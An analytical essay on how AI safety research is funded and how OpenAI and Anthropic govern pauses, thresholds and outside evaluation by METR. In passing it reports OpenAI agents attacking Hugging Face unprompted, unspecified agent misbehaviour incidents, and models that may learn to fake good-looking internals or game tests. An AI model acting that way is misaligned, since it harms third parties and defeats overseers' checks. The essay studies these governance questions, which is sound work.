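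Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether an AI company should take compute for safety research from its customers or from its research on stronger models. Taking it from research delays new models, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait, while taking it from customers does not change when the models arrive. Gan finds that taking compute from customers is a smaller loss than taking it from research if customers stand to gain a great deal from the finished models, and a larger loss if they do not.

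In the model, moving customers' compute to safety early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These figures are not forecasts, because nobody has measured how quickly safety research lowers risk. Gan also finds that a company loses little by committing a fixed share of compute to safety before it knows how well the research will work, unless safety work also speeds up capabilities. That weakens one excuse for vague promises, though the exception may apply often, as it did with human feedback.

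### Does private money prefer safety that sells?

A company has a reason to prefer safety work that improves its product. External harm falls on people who are neither funders nor customers, as Concorde's sonic boom did. Suppose a method costs $10 million and would prevent $4 million of harm to customers and $30 million to everyone else. The company can charge customers at most $4 million for it, so it would lose money on a method worth $34 million to the public. If the method also made the product $8 million more valuable, the company would pay for it.

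Human feedback fits this account well. Safety researchers helped invent it, and it spread through the industry because it made models pleasant to use. OpenAI's behaviour after it closed its Superalignment team also fits. Kahn reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wanted much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. Testing a current model helps the company sell it, though it is also a sensible way to learn.

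Interpretability is the best evidence against the claim. Anthropic funded interpretability research for years before it could sell any of the work, using chips and staff that could have gone to Claude. Goodfire raised $50 million less than a year after it was founded.

But investors in Goodfire were betting on future sales, as venture funds do. The company was already developing a platform, Ember, with customers, and by 2026 it was also offering interpretability as a way to design models. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* describes a dispute among safety researchers about this use of interpretability. If developers train a model until its internal patterns look good, the model may learn to produce good-looking patterns without behaving any better. Inspecting those patterns would then no longer be an independent check on the model.

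Private investors will pay for safety research that earns nothing yet, but mostly when they can see how it might make money. Nearly all the known money for mathematical guarantees and for LawZero came from governments and donors. Anthropic's years of interpretability research are harder to explain by profit alone. The evidence is also incomplete, because there are no funding records for methods that nobody would fund.

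Donors are not fully independent of the industry either. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Moskovitz also invested in the company. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both fortunes depend heavily on AI, and asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Stan estimates the next wave of giving at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since listed, but much of the money has not yet been donated. A crash would shrink the budgets of both the companies' safety teams and their outside critics, just as a shared flaw can make several designs fail at once.

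### Who can study the strongest models

Some critics want less money to go to AI companies. The companies reply that some dangers may appear only in the strongest models, and that researchers cannot study a model they cannot use. On this view, funding a leading laboratory also pays for safety research that nobody else could do.

The argument is partly right. Outsiders can download models such as DeepSeek's V3 and look inside them, but the strongest models stay on their owners' machines. A method that works on a small model may also fail on a large one, just as methods that worked at small scale failed in the chemical plants RAND studied.

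But researchers can study a strong model without owning it. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Goodfire and three non-profit groups, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on its premises. The groups' budgets are tiny beside OpenAI's, so they needed its permission to do this work. Rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators.

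Even at OpenAI, one of the best-funded AI companies in the world, the Superalignment team could not, by most accounts, get enough chips.

Outside assessors depend on the goodwill of the company they assess, because it can narrow their work or decline to renew it. Goodfire also has a conflict of interest, since Anthropic is one of its investors and it examines a rival's models. OpenAI's disclosure rules should reveal this conflict but cannot remove it.

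The reply also assumes that somebody will build the strongest models anyway. A reader commenting on *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, the company's account of its strategy, argued that releasing Claude would only intensify the race. If so, funding a laboratory supports safety research but also adds to the danger that makes the research necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. Even if 6% of that went to safety, about $750 billion would go to building stronger models and serving customers.

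## Can funded AI companies slow down? 2023 to 2026

A company that has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of computing may find it hard to stop, even if its staff think the next model is too dangerous. The treaty between Britain and France gave them no way out of Concorde. AI companies have investors, lenders and long contracts to satisfy, and some have set up boards, trusts and written policies to keep the option of stopping.

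### What a pause would cost

A company that stops training new models can keep selling the ones it has. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares, and that it took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $67 billion a year. If its computing commitments of roughly $800 billion fell evenly over eight years, they would cost $100 billion a year, not counting salaries and other costs.

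| Yearly revenue during the pause | Yearly shortfall | How long the cash lasts |
|---|---|---|
| $67 billion, as before | $33 billion | 4 years |
| Half as much | $66 billion | 2 years |
| None | $100 billion | 16 months |

The eight years are a guess. Anthropic could probably resell some of the computing while chips are scarce. On these figures it could afford to pause for a year if most of its customers stayed, but they might leave for a rival that had not paused. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its competitors if it did not use AI to build better AI. A company that had borrowed to build its own data centres could afford only a shorter pause.

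### OpenAI's board and foundation

OpenAI's founders put a non-profit board in charge so that investors could not set the pace. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

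Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so they stood to lose a lot if the company collapsed. The board had not tried to stop a particular model, and some staff may have thought it was wrong about Altman. Still, the board could not keep him out, even though it had full legal power to dismiss him.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27%. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety and security committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk rules would allow it. Delaware's attorney general listed this power among the conditions for not opposing the change.

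As far as is publicly known, the committee has never halted a release. Even if it did, OpenAI's researchers could still use the unreleased model to help build the next one. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so the two boards were unlikely to disagree.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with regulators so that it could sell shares, describes two special shares that carry no right to profits. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake, who use it to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The other belongs to the seven founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else.

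Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders keep this majority even if they give away 98% of their ordinary shares. They lose it only when fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 days. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares, so neither they nor public investors can outvote the founders to make Anthropic speed up or slow down.

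The Trust could in principle replace directors until the board ordered a halt. But Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the filing. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust has appointed directors, including the chief executive of the drug company Novartis in April 2026, but is not known to have removed anyone over safety. In October 2026 one of its five seats was empty. Mowshowitz thought the trustees looked well suited to governing a company but not especially to judging AI safety.

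### Thresholds that a company sets for itself

Several AI companies have published policies that describe dangerous abilities and list the safeguards a model with those abilities would need. These thresholds resemble the milestones in staged funding, except that the company sets them, judges whether its models have reached them and can change the rules.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the version that replaced it in early 2026 as the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates its own plans from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, and writes of those measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

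An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* is more critical. It treats the pause as the only commitment that had bound the company, and points out that Anthropic raised more money and filed to go public after dropping it. That sequence does not prove that money was the motive, though Anthropic did drop the commitment before having to act on it.

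OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, rates abilities as "High" or "Critical". In the April 2025 edition, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It has since rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks. The rating led OpenAI to add safeguards but did not keep GPT-6.2 Astra off the market.

After a run of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Their managers chose to do this without being forced to, and neither a trust nor a foundation is known to have ordered it.

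### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects its pace of progress to double, so that one year brings what would have taken two at the baseline rate. Automation must be a plausible cause of a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

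*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of Anthropic's filing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it admitted that this had already occurred. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

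Counting expectations is sensible, because faster progress shows up in test scores only after the research behind it is over. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

Meeting the threshold didn't require Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for the company to record all critical AI development, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and strengthen security and testing. Anthropic said it was still working out the implications.

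### METR's estimate

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had spent eleven weeks examining the same question from inside Anthropic, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. METR accepted no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models.

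| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of test scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If that guess is right and the pace has doubled, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI has multiplied it by about 1.7, which is less than two. Whether Anthropic had already crossed its threshold depends partly on the choice of baseline.

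The same choice of wording mattered in August, when Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company also wrote in the private version of its report that exceeding two overall seemed plausible, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. At that rate, a year brings 23.6 months of progress, eleven days less than a factor of two would bring, so METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

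METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that. METR had also criticised Anthropic's February report, which counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR (2026) agreed with that report's conclusion that the risk was very low but thought its evidence did not establish this.

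### Could outside testers settle the argument?

The British laser team settled the dispute over the Soviet tokamak because both sides trusted its method, and it published its measurements. METR had less freedom to publish. Its terms with Anthropic let it report its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but the company could remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a real danger, since a slowdown would be harder if rivals learned how to speed up. But without that evidence, readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

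Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and that much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR could estimate how fast scores were rising, but this does not establish whether the next model would be safe to train. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. A company may also have trained a model to do well on the available tests.

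AI companies choose their own evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promised METR access similar to an employee's and ruled out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, that METR has too few staff, and that its staff have friends at the companies it examines. METR discloses the social ties and says it shares a building with some AI company staff. It has publicly criticized two Anthropic reports, which suggests the ties have not kept it quiet. The comparison with banks still fails on authority, because supervisors can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR can only publish.

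The government-funded UK AI Security Institute studies a narrower question. It reported on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with no human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The test had no active defenders, the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start.

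This is close to a decisive test of one ability, because a model either gets into the network or doesn't. The result supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating, but nobody had agreed beforehand that such a result should stop a release or a training run.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers also rely on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

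The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote that they feared messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since employees can break a company's confidentiality rules while doing useful safety work. Outsiders haven't seen the messages, so they can't tell whether OpenAI applied its rules fairly. Either way, researchers at OpenAI now have a reason to tell evaluators less.

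On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Axios did not establish how many employees hold these views. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The point about internal models is sound, because they can still cause accidents and speed up research.

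### Is it legal to slow down together?

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He said Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies, but limits on the rate of progress would need the other companies to cooperate and some help from government. Altman said OpenAI would accept evaluators too, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

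On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrict competition. They want an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the case rests almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance. They argue that both men knew the legal risk, because Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

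A company that slows down on its own breaks no antitrust law, so the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. Similar public statements may not be enough to prove one. Even if the plaintiffs succeed, a safety motive might not be a valid defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". A leading company gains from a slowdown that applies to everyone, because its rivals cannot catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown. But these incentives don't show that the danger is invented, and Karpf grants that the concern may be genuine. In November,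 most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

If a law set the limits, the companies would not have to agree on them among themselves. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress that has not passed, would let the government require limits on how fast AI abilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Amodei now also wants legal speed limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

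### Delay or accidents: which costs more?

Some direct evidence supports the claim that investors punish delay. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% from the second quarter to the third, which counted as a disappointment. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that the news lowered the company's expected value by about 4%. A pause would presumably lower it by more, and many employees hold shares.

Investors will still buy shares in companies whose founders they can't overrule. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can demand the most control, so control may not have caused the difference. Anthropic's investors knew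 when they bought their shares that their control would be limited.

There is less evidence that caution benefits a company. Amodei writes that people have joined Anthropic because of particular safety practices, and that rival employers became more interested in those practices when candidates told them this. He also says Anthropic has several times given up revenue for its mission. He has a stake in these claims, and nobody can separate the effect of Anthropic's caution from the effect of its models' quality.

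AI accidents have cost little so far. OpenAI went on releasing new models after the attack on Hugging Face, which Amodei says did minimal economic damage. In other industries, a serious accident can be very expensive. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and the crashes and grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion. No American agency can yet order an AI model out of use in the same way.

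Amodei thinks a more capable group of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose a three-month delay costs a company $2 billion in profit and lowers the chance of a $300 billion accident by one percentage point. The delay prevents $3 billion of harm on average, so the public should want it. But if courts would make the company pay only a third of the damage, leaving others to bear the rest, the delay saves the company $1 billion on average, less than it costs. The delay would be profitable only if the company expected to be liable for more than $200 billion.

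The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Until it or a similar law passes, developers face legal risk whether or not they slow down, since the consumers suing over the slowdown are also seeking damages.
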